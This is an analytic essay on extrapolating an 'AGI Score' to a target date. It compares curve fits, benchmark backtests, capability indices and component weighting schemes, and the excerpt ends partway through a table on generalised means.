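The logit curve is the most defensible of the four, since it comes from a theory of testing and stays between 0% and 100%. But it still rests on choices that can't be confirmed from the scores. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, distinguishes ability in item response theory from accuracy on a test. A tester observes accuracy, whereas ability is a parameter of a particular model, and a different model would give a different ability for the same answers.

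The date when the AGI Score is projected to reach 95% depends on the choice of S-curve. A logistic curve gives August 2030, the bell curve's cumulative distribution gives January 2030, and a Gompertz curve with its ceiling at 100% gives May 2032. All three pass through 27% and 57%, and each assumes that some quantity grows steadily, but that quantity is different for each curve.

The logit curve above also assumes steady growth. When Ho and colleagues tracked the best models over time on their capability scale, they found that growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. GPT-4 came out before that change and GPT-5 after it, so a curve through both averages the slower and faster rates. If the AGI Score's logit moved in proportion to this scale and the faster rate continued, the score would reach 95% around the middle of 2029, about a year earlier than on the logit curve.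 This correction is shaky, because when Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average.

The simplest form of item response theory also assumes that a single ability underlies all the answers, and that items are independent of one another once ability is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends the theory for AI benchmarks but warns that the independence assumption can be a problem for some of them. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) cautions that an item's difficulty may shift too often to be useful, because AI systems are few and change constantly, whereas psychologists estimate difficulty from a large and fairly stable population of people.

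These worries are fairly serious for the AGI Score. It is a sum of points that graders award when a model meets set thresholds, and 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 has a 57% chance of passing a randomly chosen task. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. A single ability could produce that pattern only if every memory task were far harder than the mathematics, but people often find the memory tasks easier. Anyone who applies a logit to the total is using a formula from exams without the item-by-item data that would justify it.

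### Lines drawn through real benchmarks

We can check straight-line extrapolations against actual scores on three difficult benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, with the same kind of visual puzzle. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a small set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games in which a system has to work out both the rules and the goal.

Each row below extends a straight line through two scores, once in percentages and once in logits, and compares each line with a later score. Where only the month of a score is known, the calculation uses the middle of that month.

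| Benchmark | Scores used | Line reaches 100% | Checked in | Line | Logit line | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025), 37.6% (November 2025) | November 2026 | February 2026 | 52% | 68% | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025), 84.6% (February 2026) | April 2026 | September 2026 | over 100% | over 99% | 95.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025), 48% (May 2026) | May 2027 | September 2026 | 65% | 74% | 97.6% |
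| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (April 2026), 30.16% (July 2026) | February 2027 | September 2026 | 43% | 77% | 62.7% |

The straight line was too low in three cases and too high in the one where it started near the top of the scale, as one would expect if scores follow an S-curve. Both errors occurred on ARC-AGI-2. The 37.6% score was from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the ARC tests, named the top verified commercial model at the end of that year. A line through that score badly underestimated the next few months' results. By February, a new line projected a score of 100% in the spring, but in September the score was still five points short.

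Even so, the line from November would have given about 90% for September 2026, five points below the actual score, although it had missed the February score by more than 30 points. The jump and the slowdown that followed roughly cancelled out, so a forecaster who checked only in September would have thought the method worked.

The logit line came closer than the straight line in all four cases, though barely in the second. In the other three, it still missed by 14 to 23 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Accounting for the ends of the scale helped, but it doesn't make growth steady, which the method also needs. These four calculations cover three prominent tests that all saw dramatic gains, so the size of the misses may not be typical.

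ARC-AGI-3 is the hardest case for any curve, because its first scores showed no trend to extrapolate. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, while people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April, and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. A line through the spring's scores is flat, so it never reaches 100%. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September.

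The design of the test probably explains part of the flat start. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels combine what a player learned in earlier ones. To get full marks for a level, a system has to solve it in as few moves as a person would. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two spring models and found that they sometimes beat a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level with a false idea of what clicking did, then failed the second, where that idea no longer worked. A model can get much better at understanding the games and gain almost no points. Once it can apply a correct theory from one level to the next, it starts to earn points on many levels at once.

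Ho and colleagues had this problem at the low end of the scale. Nearly all their scores on the newest benchmarks came from the flat bottom of the S, and they thought their method likely made these benchmarks look harder than they were. A forecaster who sees a score of 0.43% can't tell whether the steep part is three months or ten years away.

Changes to the tests also affect these comparisons. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) gives about 5% as the best score on the original 50 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected set of 43 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The 48% in between came from Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI dates to 8 May 2026, a month before the corrected set appeared. If the co-mathematician had failed all seven of the removed problems, dropping them would have raised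 its score only to about 56%. Repairs to the remaining problems could have added more, so nobody can say exactly how much of the later jump was progress in mathematics. But the line missed by more than 30 points, and the smaller set alone explains at most about eight of them.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend as much on the software around the model as on the set of games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records of play. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Sol already had the ability, but the official setup hid it. The September score of 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard setup, in which a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. TNW's *OpenAI’s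 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for Sol on that setup and 99.9% for Astra on a different one, and criticises coverage, including its own, that set the two figures side by side. A line through those two figures would reflect the change of setup as well as the change of model.

Training on similar puzzles can also change the shape of the curve. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' models have trained, by accident or on purpose, on large numbers of puzzles resembling those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention the colours or the name of the test. If such training contributed to the jump in ARC-AGI-2 scores, part of the curve reflects when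 developers started focusing on the test.

The AGI Score might rise more smoothly than any of these benchmarks because it adds up ten components. If they climb at different times, steep gains in one can offset slow progress in another, and the sum of their S-curves can look almost straight for years. This is the best argument for the straight-line baseline, but it weakens near 100%, when few components still have points to gain and the total follows their curves.

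### A scale with no top

Someone who wants to extrapolate in a straight line can look for a scale on which that makes sense. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built on the method of Ho and colleagues, is an attempt at one. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains that the index is needed because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them.

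The index links benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. If many models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is. A newer model that has taken only the hard test can then be placed on the same scale as an older model that has taken only the easy one. In the 2025 paper, a computer adjusted a capability for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks, until the logistic formula matched 1,324 scores as closely as possible. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks for the index.

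Each benchmark still ends at 100%, but the index doesn't, because researchers can add a harder benchmark when models get close to 100% on an old one. The index's scale therefore doesn't force gains to shrink as scores rise. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The baseline line needs this property, which the AGI Score lacks. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.3, with an uncertainty range of 158.4 to 170.3.

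Ho and colleagues tested a straight line on their own scale by forecasting as if it were September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the cut-off. They picked that date because it was about the worst possible one for the method, so a slight miss is a respectable result. The miss is hard to compare directly with those on single benchmarks because the units differ.

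The index has no upper limit, but it also has no score defined as AGI. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore had to fix the scale by convention, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI describes absolute values as meaningless by themselves. A forecaster can extend the line to 170 or 200 and read off a date, but neither number stands for AGI.

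The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people and AI models on the same scale by treating nine levels of human performance, from the average person to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. A single scale didn't work because no one ordering of difficulty fits everyone. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA-type science questions, while many models show the reverse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one.

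The dates then differ by ability. On scientific knowledge, the best models had already passed every human level by August 2026. On long practical tasks, the trend passes the level of a committee of experts in mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, it reaches the level of a single expert in spring 2027 and that of the top performers in mid-2028. These dates come from six of the study's ten runs. The other four fit the scores equally well but place the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models are still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

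## Where the missing points are

Hendrycks and colleagues score each of the ten components as well as the total, so a forecaster can see that the 43 points GPT-5 lacks mostly don't resemble the 30 it gained over GPT-4.

Ten of the points gained came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 now has full marks. Another ten came from vision and hearing, and most of the rest came from on-the-spot reasoning.

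Of the 43 missing points, 23 are in components whose scores didn't change: ten in long-term memory storage, seven in speed and six in long-term memory retrieval. The other 20 are in the five components whose scores rose but didn't reach full marks.

### Gains that can't be repeated

Each component can add at most ten points to the total, however far a system exceeds the human standard. GPT-5 earned all ten in mathematics, on material ranging from school competitions to undergraduate courses. In algebra, for example, a score above 90% on one part of a public dataset is enough for full marks, provided the system hasn't memorised the answers. The later jump in scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 therefore adds nothing to the AGI Score.

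The cap slows the projected total immediately. The components that still have room gained 20 points in 877 days, or 8.3 a year, while the total gained 12.5 a year. To keep the total on the baseline, those components would have had to gain points 50% faster as soon as GPT-5 came out.

Vision and hearing still have points to gain, but their first points were probably the easiest to get. In visual perception, a system earns two points for proficiency at any one of five tasks, such as recognising everyday objects, and the other two only for proficiency at all five. Speech recognition is worth four points, and a system gets them all by transcribing clean and noisy recordings about as accurately as people do. GPT-5 still lacks four points in auditory processing, one each for speech sounds (such as whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme), rhythm, musical judgement and a better voice.

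The size of these gains also depends on which version of GPT-4 the graders scored. Hendrycks and colleagues say theirs could not perceive or generate images and had no audio abilities, which fits the version available to the public for the first six months. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, the model could already take images as input in March 2023 and handled photographs, diagrams and screenshots much as it handled text, but image input was still a research preview. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced on 25 September that voice and image features were starting to reach users, and its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the broad release of GPT-4 with vision.

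The baseline's starting date of 14 March therefore looks right, but some of the gain in vision came from OpenAI publicly releasing an ability the model already had.

Scoring the September version instead would start the line later, making it steeper, but also higher, making it flatter. If that version had earned five extra points, for a score of 32%, the line would reach 100% in October 2028. With ten extra points, it would get there in August 2029.

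### One line for each component

A forecaster who takes the caps seriously can extrapolate the components separately. If a component went from a points to b points between the two models, its score t days after GPT-5's release is

min(10, b + (b − a) × t/877),

and the AGI Score is the sum of the ten results.

| Component | Points gained | Points missing | Full at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
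| Reading and writing | 4 | 0 | already full |
| Mathematics | 6 | 0 | already full |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | March 2027 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | January 2028 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | March 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | October 2032 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | never |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | never |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | never |

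The total rises more slowly each time a component reaches its maximum. In January 2029, when the baseline line reaches 100%, the total is about 74%. From March 2029, only working memory is still rising, by less than a point a year. The total reaches 77% in October 2032 and stays there.

This forecast is no better than January 2029. It assumes that a component whose score didn't change in 877 days never will, and the same assumption would have been badly wrong in 2023. GPT-4 scored zero in four components, and its predecessor GPT-3, which worked only with text, could hardly have scored higher in any of them. A forecaster comparing the two models would have projected zero for all four indefinitely. Long-term memory storage did stay at zero, but reasoning, vision and hearing together later gained 17 points, more than half of the total rise.

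An unchanged score can also hide progress below a pass mark. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned three of the ten speed points, for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Several of the other speed tests involve images or sound. Hendrycks and colleagues describe GPT-4's speed at such tasks as nonexistent and GPT-5's as slow. GPT-5 gained no points for this improvement because a system gets a point only when it is at least as fast as an average well-educated adult.

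The individual lines also rest on very few points. Working memory's date of 2032 comes from a gain of two. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 five points for working memory in their summary table but four in their detailed table, which accounts for the stray total of 58%. With the extra point, working memory would reach its maximum score in August 2029, more than three years earlier.

The answer depends on how finely the forecaster divides the score, which is the clearest sign of a problem with the method. Hendrycks and colleagues break the ten components into 47 narrower abilities, such as geometry or visual perception, and the forecaster could apply the same method to those abilities or to each individual point.

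| What the forecaster extrapolates | Number of lines | Where the total stops |
|---|---|---|
| The AGI Score as a whole | 1 | 100% |
| Components | 10 | 77% |
| Narrower abilities | 47 | 68% |
| Single points | 100 | 57% |

The last row follows because if GPT-5 already has a point, there is nothing more to gain, and if it doesn't, GPT-4 didn't have it either, so the line is flat. All four rows use the same two sets of grades, so the 77% ceiling reflects a choice about how to tally the points and provides little evidence about AI.

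The comparison is still useful because it shows what would have to happen for the baseline line to hold. At their past pace, the five components that rose would supply about 17 of the missing 43 points by January 2029. The other 26 would have to come from faster progress in those five and from full marks in storage, retrieval and speed. The January 2029 date therefore requires three components with no recorded gain to reach ten within three and a half years of GPT-5's release. The past scores give no reason to expect that, though there may be good reasons elsewhere.

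### Sorting the gaps by difficulty

Khoja and Hiscott look for such reasons by sorting the gaps into routine engineering, standard breakthroughs and paradigm shifts. They use "paradigm shift" to mean an advance on the scale of pretrained Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models.

They think gaining 32 of the missing points would take routine work, and gaining the ten for long-term memory storage would take a standard breakthrough. They don't think any of the gaps is likely to need a paradigm shift. They don't discuss the remaining point, in general knowledge, because the gap is so small.

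The 32 missing points involve fewer separate problems than their spread over six components suggests. All six points missing from working memory are for remembering images, sounds or combinations of the two, since GPT-5 already has full marks for text. Two of the three missing from reasoning appear to be for visual puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues set these puzzles, Raven's Progressive Matrices, both as drawings and in words. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people on the drawings but better than most on verbal versions, where they score 15 to 40 points higher. Together with the ten points missing from vision and hearing, this makes 18 points that depend on perceiving or producing images and sound. Scores in these four components could therefore rise or stall together, depending on progress in perception.

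The pass marks show how far GPT-5's generation of models had to go on some of these gaps.

| Gap | Points | Pass mark | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Above 80% on each of five tests | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of one of them, SPACE |
| Remaining visual perception | 2 | Proficiency at five tasks, including above 85% on IntPhys 2 | The best models were slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2 |
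| Spatial navigation memory | 1 | Above 80% on VSI-Bench and above 90% on MindCube Tiny | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 4 | Below 5% hallucinations on SimpleQA | GPT-5's rate was above 30% |

The case for routine progress is strongest on spatial tasks, where Khoja and Hiscott can point to a trend. On the same part of SPACE, which tests spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 27 points higher fifteen months later. People average 88.9%. On MindCube, GPT-4o scored 38.8%. If both scores kept rising at the same rate, the SPACE score would have passed 80% early in 2026 and the MindCube score would pass 90% in mid-2027. These projections have all the faults already described of straight lines on bounded scales, and the two points for visual reasoning also require 80% on tests of mental folding, charts, robot-style scenes and clock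 faces. Still, scores on both tests have been rising at a useful speed.

There was no such trend on IntPhys 2, a test in which a system watches short videos and judges whether the events are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott say only that general progress tends to lift many abilities and that a big improvement wouldn't surprise them. They acknowledge that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and others have argued that intuitive physics may need more fundamental advances. But a system that fails IntPhys 2 loses just two points, in visual perception, so it could still score 98% even if LeCun is right.

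Scores on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 have risen fastest since 2025, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports top results for GPT-5.5 in abstract visual reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott argued in 2025 that models' remaining trouble with such puzzles was mostly perception. They cited an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse.

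The later scores don't show whether models now see better, because a model can receive an ARC puzzle as a grid of numbers and solve it without seeing anything. The AGI Score's picture version of Raven's matrices would be a better test. Hendrycks and colleagues relate the games in ARC-AGI-3 to their adaptation item, in which a system has to notice that an unstated sorting rule has changed. The steep rise in scores on those games could therefore add at most that item's one point.

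### Two gaps that routine work had not closed

Khoja and Hiscott assign the 13 missing points in retrieval and speed to routine engineering. That classification is questionable, because OpenAI did routine engineering throughout the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and neither score changed.

For speed, their explanation is reasonable. They say developers make models faster and cheaper every year at a fixed level of performance. But GPT-5 sometimes reasons at length about simple tasks, and the scoring rules penalize unnecessary thinking time. A developer that uses each gain in speed for longer reasoning could keep failing the reaction-time tests for years, even with no technical obstacle to passing them. The seven missing points come from tasks such as saying "hello" immediately, comparing two numbers and drawing circles with a virtual mouse, and whether models earn them depends partly on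 whether anyone wants them to.

Khoja and Hiscott treat the lower hallucination rates of Anthropic's Claude models as evidence that known methods work. The pass mark may also be easier to reach than the gap between 30% and 5% suggests, because a model can avoid a false answer on SimpleQA by declining to give one. A developer could lower the rate by getting a model to decline more of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, without teaching it new facts.

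The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging for OpenAI's own models. In April, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had achieved the highest accuracy yet on its AA-Omniscience test but still trailed the leading models on hallucination. The test adds points for right answers, subtracts points for false ones and gives zero for refusals (*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*). GPT-5.5 gained 14 points over GPT-5.4, but Artificial Analysis attributed most of the gain to greater knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination. A model can thus score much higher on a test that penalises false answers while making little progress on the four points that the AGI Score reserves for avoiding them.

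A single system also has to earn all the points. Khoja and Hiscott use Claude to show that hallucination is tractable, and they use Sesame AI, a start-up whose voice models were well ahead of those from the largest companies, to show that hearing and speech are. GPT-5 earned the full marks in mathematics. A forecaster who adds up the best result in each area gets the score of a system that nobody has built. Combining the strengths may well be routine too, but it's additional work, and GPT-5.5 shows that the model with the most knowledge isn't necessarily the one that hallucinates least.

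### Learning after training

Khoja and Hiscott call long-term memory storage the most uncertain of the gaps. Developers freeze a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) when training ends, so nothing it encounters in use changes it permanently. Models therefore lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

The tasks are modest by human standards. A tester shows the system some faces with names, a short story, a phone number or a procedure for cleaning up data. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, or sometimes a week's worth, the tester opens a new session and asks about what the system was shown. One task checks whether the system still signs off emails as the user asked, without a reminder. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of these tasks.

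The argument that a standard breakthrough will be enough rests mainly on the attention the problem now gets. Khoja and Hiscott cite August 2025 remarks by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei was the most specific. He said that models already learn from their context, the text available to them during a session, and suggested that developers could train them to do this better or even update their weights during a session. He said there were "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now".

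Sceptics can reasonably reply that this is a list of intentions. Amodei introduced his suggestions with "maybe" and said that they "could perhaps" work, and all three men run companies that benefit from optimism. Researchers have also known since the 1980s about catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network trained on new material to lose some of what it learned earlier. A system that stores users' preferences by changing its weights has to do this for a great many users without damaging the rest of what it has learned. The problem may be solved soon now that large companies are working on it, but it has been studied for decades, which is a reason to doubt that the next idea will be enough.

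The comparison with reasoning models also has a selection effect, because they are the example of a standard breakthrough only because they worked. To judge the chance of another breakthrough on a problem chosen in advance, a forecaster would need to know how many similar problems had looked close to a solution and how many of those stayed unsolved. Khoja and Hiscott don't give these numbers.

In the same month, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a much longer estimate of around a decade for AGI as a whole. Khoja and Hiscott concede that he may define AGI differently than they do. But if storage did take until 2035 and every other gap closed long before, the AGI Score would stay at 90% for years, and its earlier rise would have given no sign of the plateau.

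The evidence since then is limited. Hendrycks and colleagues list no storage score for any model after GPT-5, and Thompson's entry on learning without forgetting is only his judgement of an announcement. The most relevant results come from systems that work around the problem, and it is unclear whether workarounds should count.

### Whether notes and long contexts count as memory

A system with frozen weights can still appear to remember earlier work by rereading a long record of it or searching its own notes. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that such methods help within a single game.

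Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept long context windows or retrieval-augmented generation as long-term memory. They argue that rereading long contexts takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They object to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, because it hides two weaknesses. The system can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting, updatable record of its own experience. As an example of real storage, they suggest a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

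Their test rules only partly support this position. Each memory test must take place in a new session, so the system can't rely on a single long context. Testers must also disable external tools, but the only example given is internet search, and it is unclear from the rules whether a file the system wrote itself counts as an external tool.

The best argument for counting such a file is that the tasks specify results. If a system greets a person by name after 48 hours' worth of other work, most users won't care whether the name was in its weights or on a disk. Hendrycks and colleagues are flexible about methods on other tasks, allowing internet search for questions about current affairs and a virtual mouse for the pointer test. They also give points for generating complicated pictures, although they note that people often need tools to do that. Amodei's suggestion of updating weights during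 a session makes the distinction between weights and files even less clear.

On the other hand, people can't bring a notebook to a memory test either. A system that relies on notes also has to record the right things in advance and look them up at the right time. The sceptical essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives the example of someone who defines happiness as the number of smiles a day and ends up understanding happiness less well than before. A grader who gives ten points to any system with a searchable file may be making a similar mistake if the system can recite a procedure from the file but never gets better at carrying it out.

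The stricter reading is right for extending the baseline because it is closer to how Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 its zero, though the more generous reading may be a better guide to what a system can do for users. Roughly six of the ten storage points are for things that fit easily into a text file: a user's preferences, a procedure, the plot of a story, the history of past conversations, an exact sentence and a list of words. The other four involve faces, voices, films and drawings. If a grader accepted notes and a system used them well, the total could rise by six points, or almost six months of progress at the baseline rate, without any advance in continual learning.

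### From difficulty to a date

Khoja forecasts a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This forecast depends heavily on storage, because a system needs at least six of the ten storage points to reach 96%, the lowest whole-point score above 95%.

Khoja must therefore think the storage problem has at least a 50% chance of being mostly solved by the end of 2028, and a higher chance unless he is certain all the routine work will be done by then. This is a strong claim about the gap that he and Hiscott describe as the least predictable. Their categories don't establish it, because "standard breakthrough" describes the size of an advance, not how long it takes. They give one example and no typical waiting time. A reader could accept every category in the essay and still put the 50% date at 2032.

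Khoja's two probabilities, 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, imply that the chance of a model passing in a given year, if none has passed yet, rises over time. If that chance were constant from the essay's publication in October 2025, even odds by the end of 2028 would lead to about 68% by the end of 2030. The 80% figure implies that if no model has passed by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance that one will in the following two years. A rising chance makes sense if several pieces of work have to be finished before any system can pass. It makes less sense if the wait is mainly for one unpredictable idea, because another two years without that idea would be a reason to lower the odds.

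In a later note on the cross-posted version of his essay with Hiscott, Khoja reaffirmed the forecast. The note can be dated only to after the essay's publication on 22 October 2025. It doesn't identify the models that made him more confident, so readers can't check how they did on storage or hallucination. He also left both probabilities unchanged, although good news about the remaining gaps would normally raise them. He may have meant that he trusted the same numbers more. The threshold changed slightly, from above 95% in the essay to 95% or more in the note, which lowers the minimum from six storage points to five.

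His even-odds date is still close to the date when the baseline reaches 95%, but the two forecasts differ in how the total could get there. The baseline doesn't depend on where the points come from. Khoja and Hiscott say routine work can take the total to about 90%, but the rest has to wait for a breakthrough that might then add several points at once. Totals up to 90% aren't enough to distinguish these paths, because the baseline doesn't reach that level until late March 2028, and the total could follow it exactly until then while the score for long-term memory storage was still zero.

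## How weights and averaging rules move the date

Anyone who combines ten component scores into one total has to decide how much each counts and whether a high score in one can make up for a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten equally and add them up. A forecaster can make other choices with the same scores, and some move the projected date by years.

### An exchange rate between abilities

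A weighted average multiplies each component's score by a fixed weight and adds the results, so the weights determine how much a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. If components are scored out of ten, and reasoning has a weight of 20% and speed has 5%, a four-point gain in speed makes up for a one-point loss in reasoning.

The ten components of the AGI Score have equal weight, but the abilities within them do not. Simple reaction time is worth one point, algebra two and induction four, and speech recognition is worth twice as much as calculus. A model that lost all its algebra ability but came to match human speed on two reaction tests would keep the same total.

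Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth", though they accept that other schemes could be reasonable. Breadth is a good reason to give every component some weight, but it doesn't require the weights to be equal. A scheme with some components at 8% and others at 12% would be about as broad.

Statisticians have long had this problem with composite indicators, which combine many measures into one figure, often to rank countries. The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats weights as value judgements, whichever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which can disguise a lack of evidence for any particular choice.

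If a forecaster weights the 47 narrower abilities equally, the broader abilities get unequal weights. Speed, which has ten of the 47, makes up 21% of the total, while long-term memory storage, which has three, makes up only 6%.

The OECD also warns that people tend to choose weights by importance, although in a weighted average they act as trade-offs between components. Suppose someone considers storage the most important of ten components, gives it 30%, and splits the rest equally among the other nine. Full marks in storage are then worth almost as much as full marks in four other components together, which is much harder to defend than the view that storage matters most.

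### The same grades under other weights

The table applies four sets of weights to the grades of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The dates come from unrounded scores. The last column gives the overall score of a system with zero on storage and full marks on everything else.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100% | Score without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal components | 27 | 57 | January 2029 | 90 |
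| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning 20% each, the other six sharing 20% | 39 | 79 | November 2026 | 97 |
| Storage 30%, the other nine sharing 70% | 21 | 44 | April 2031 | 70 |
| Equal narrower abilities | 27 | 54 | September 2029 | 94 |

The second scheme gives more weight to the abilities that improved most in text-based models, so it raises GPT-5's score and makes the line steeper. The third gives a large weight to a component on which both models scored zero. The formula for the date is the same as for the baseline line, but it uses the weighted points.

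With suitable weights, the formula can give any date after GPT-5's release. Putting all the weight on mathematics gives GPT-5 a score of 100% already, while putting it all on storage gives a flat line that never reaches 100%. Equal weights on the two give August 2029, and the date moves later without limit as weight shifts from mathematics to storage.

Nobody would seriously propose those extremes, but moderate changes also move the date. Doubling the weight of mathematics to 20% and reducing the other nine weights equally brings the date forward to May 2028. Doubling the weight of storage instead delays it to January 2030. If a forecaster may choose any weights between 5% and 15%, the possible dates range from June 2027 to June 2032.

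These lines all extrapolate to the same event. As long as every component has some weight, a system reaches 100% only when it has full marks in all ten, whatever the weights are. At most one of the lines can give the right date for when that first happens, if it ever does. The gap of more than four years between November 2026 and April 2031 therefore comes entirely from how the forecaster counts partial progress, not from different standards for AGI.

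When the threshold is below 100%, the weights change what a system must be able to do to pass it. Under equal component weights, a system needs most of the storage points to pass Khoja's threshold of 95%. Under the second scheme it needs none, because full marks on everything else give it almost 97%. A forecaster who used the second scheme with the 95% threshold would therefore leave out storage, the gap that Khoja and Hiscott consider the least predictable.

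The handbook describes several ways to choose weights less arbitrarily. In one, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the measures. This works for up to ten or twelve measures, so it would suit the ten components. In another, conjoint analysis, people rank whole profiles and analysts infer the trade-offs from the rankings. For example, a panel could compare a system that is excellent at mathematics but has no lasting memory with one that is mediocre at both.

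The OECD notes that experts may weight a problem by its urgency instead of its importance. The 30% weight on storage may reflect this, since GPT-5's score of zero makes storage stand out. A panel that had seen a system with perfect memory and no hearing might have given the 30% to hearing.

In *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, Decancq and Lugo say that weights should be explicit, be chosen with the trade-offs in mind, and respect people's preferences about the dimensions. The AGI Score meets the first condition, but the third is hard to apply to it. A well-being index can be weighted by the preferences of the people whose lives it describes, but it isn't clear whose preferences should determine how much reaction time contributes to general intelligence.

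### When a strength may offset a weakness

Whatever the weights, a high enough score in one component of an arithmetic average can always offset a low score in another. The OECD illustrates this problem with two imaginary countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with 6 on all four measures. Both average 6, though their living conditions would differ greatly. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

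A weighted sum gives a proper total only if the measures are "preferentially independent", meaning that the trade-off between any two doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The handbook gives air pollution as an example where this fails, because several acidifying pollutants together do much more harm to plants than the sum of the harm each does alone.

The value of one mental ability probably also depends on the others. Remembering a procedure for a week is more useful to a system that can carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the components as deeply interdependent and compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If the comparison is right, adding up component scores is a questionable way to estimate a system's overall ability.

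Still, a simple sum is useful because it records every gain, and much of what people want from a model doesn't depend on all ten components. Whether offsetting is acceptable depends on what the total is for. The OECD accepts it for purely economic measures, but not where an analyst has decided that, say, economic growth can't make up for environmental damage. Similarly, offsetting is acceptable in an AGI Score that summarises how much of a test battery a model passes, but arguably not in one that measures how close the model is to a mind without serious gaps.

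The generalised mean covers the options between those two positions. For component scores s₁ to s₁₀, each between 0 and 1, it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. An exponent above 1 rewards uneven profiles. Under all these rules, a system with full marks on all ten components scores 100%, so the lines are again supposed to date the same event.

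| Exponent | Name | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
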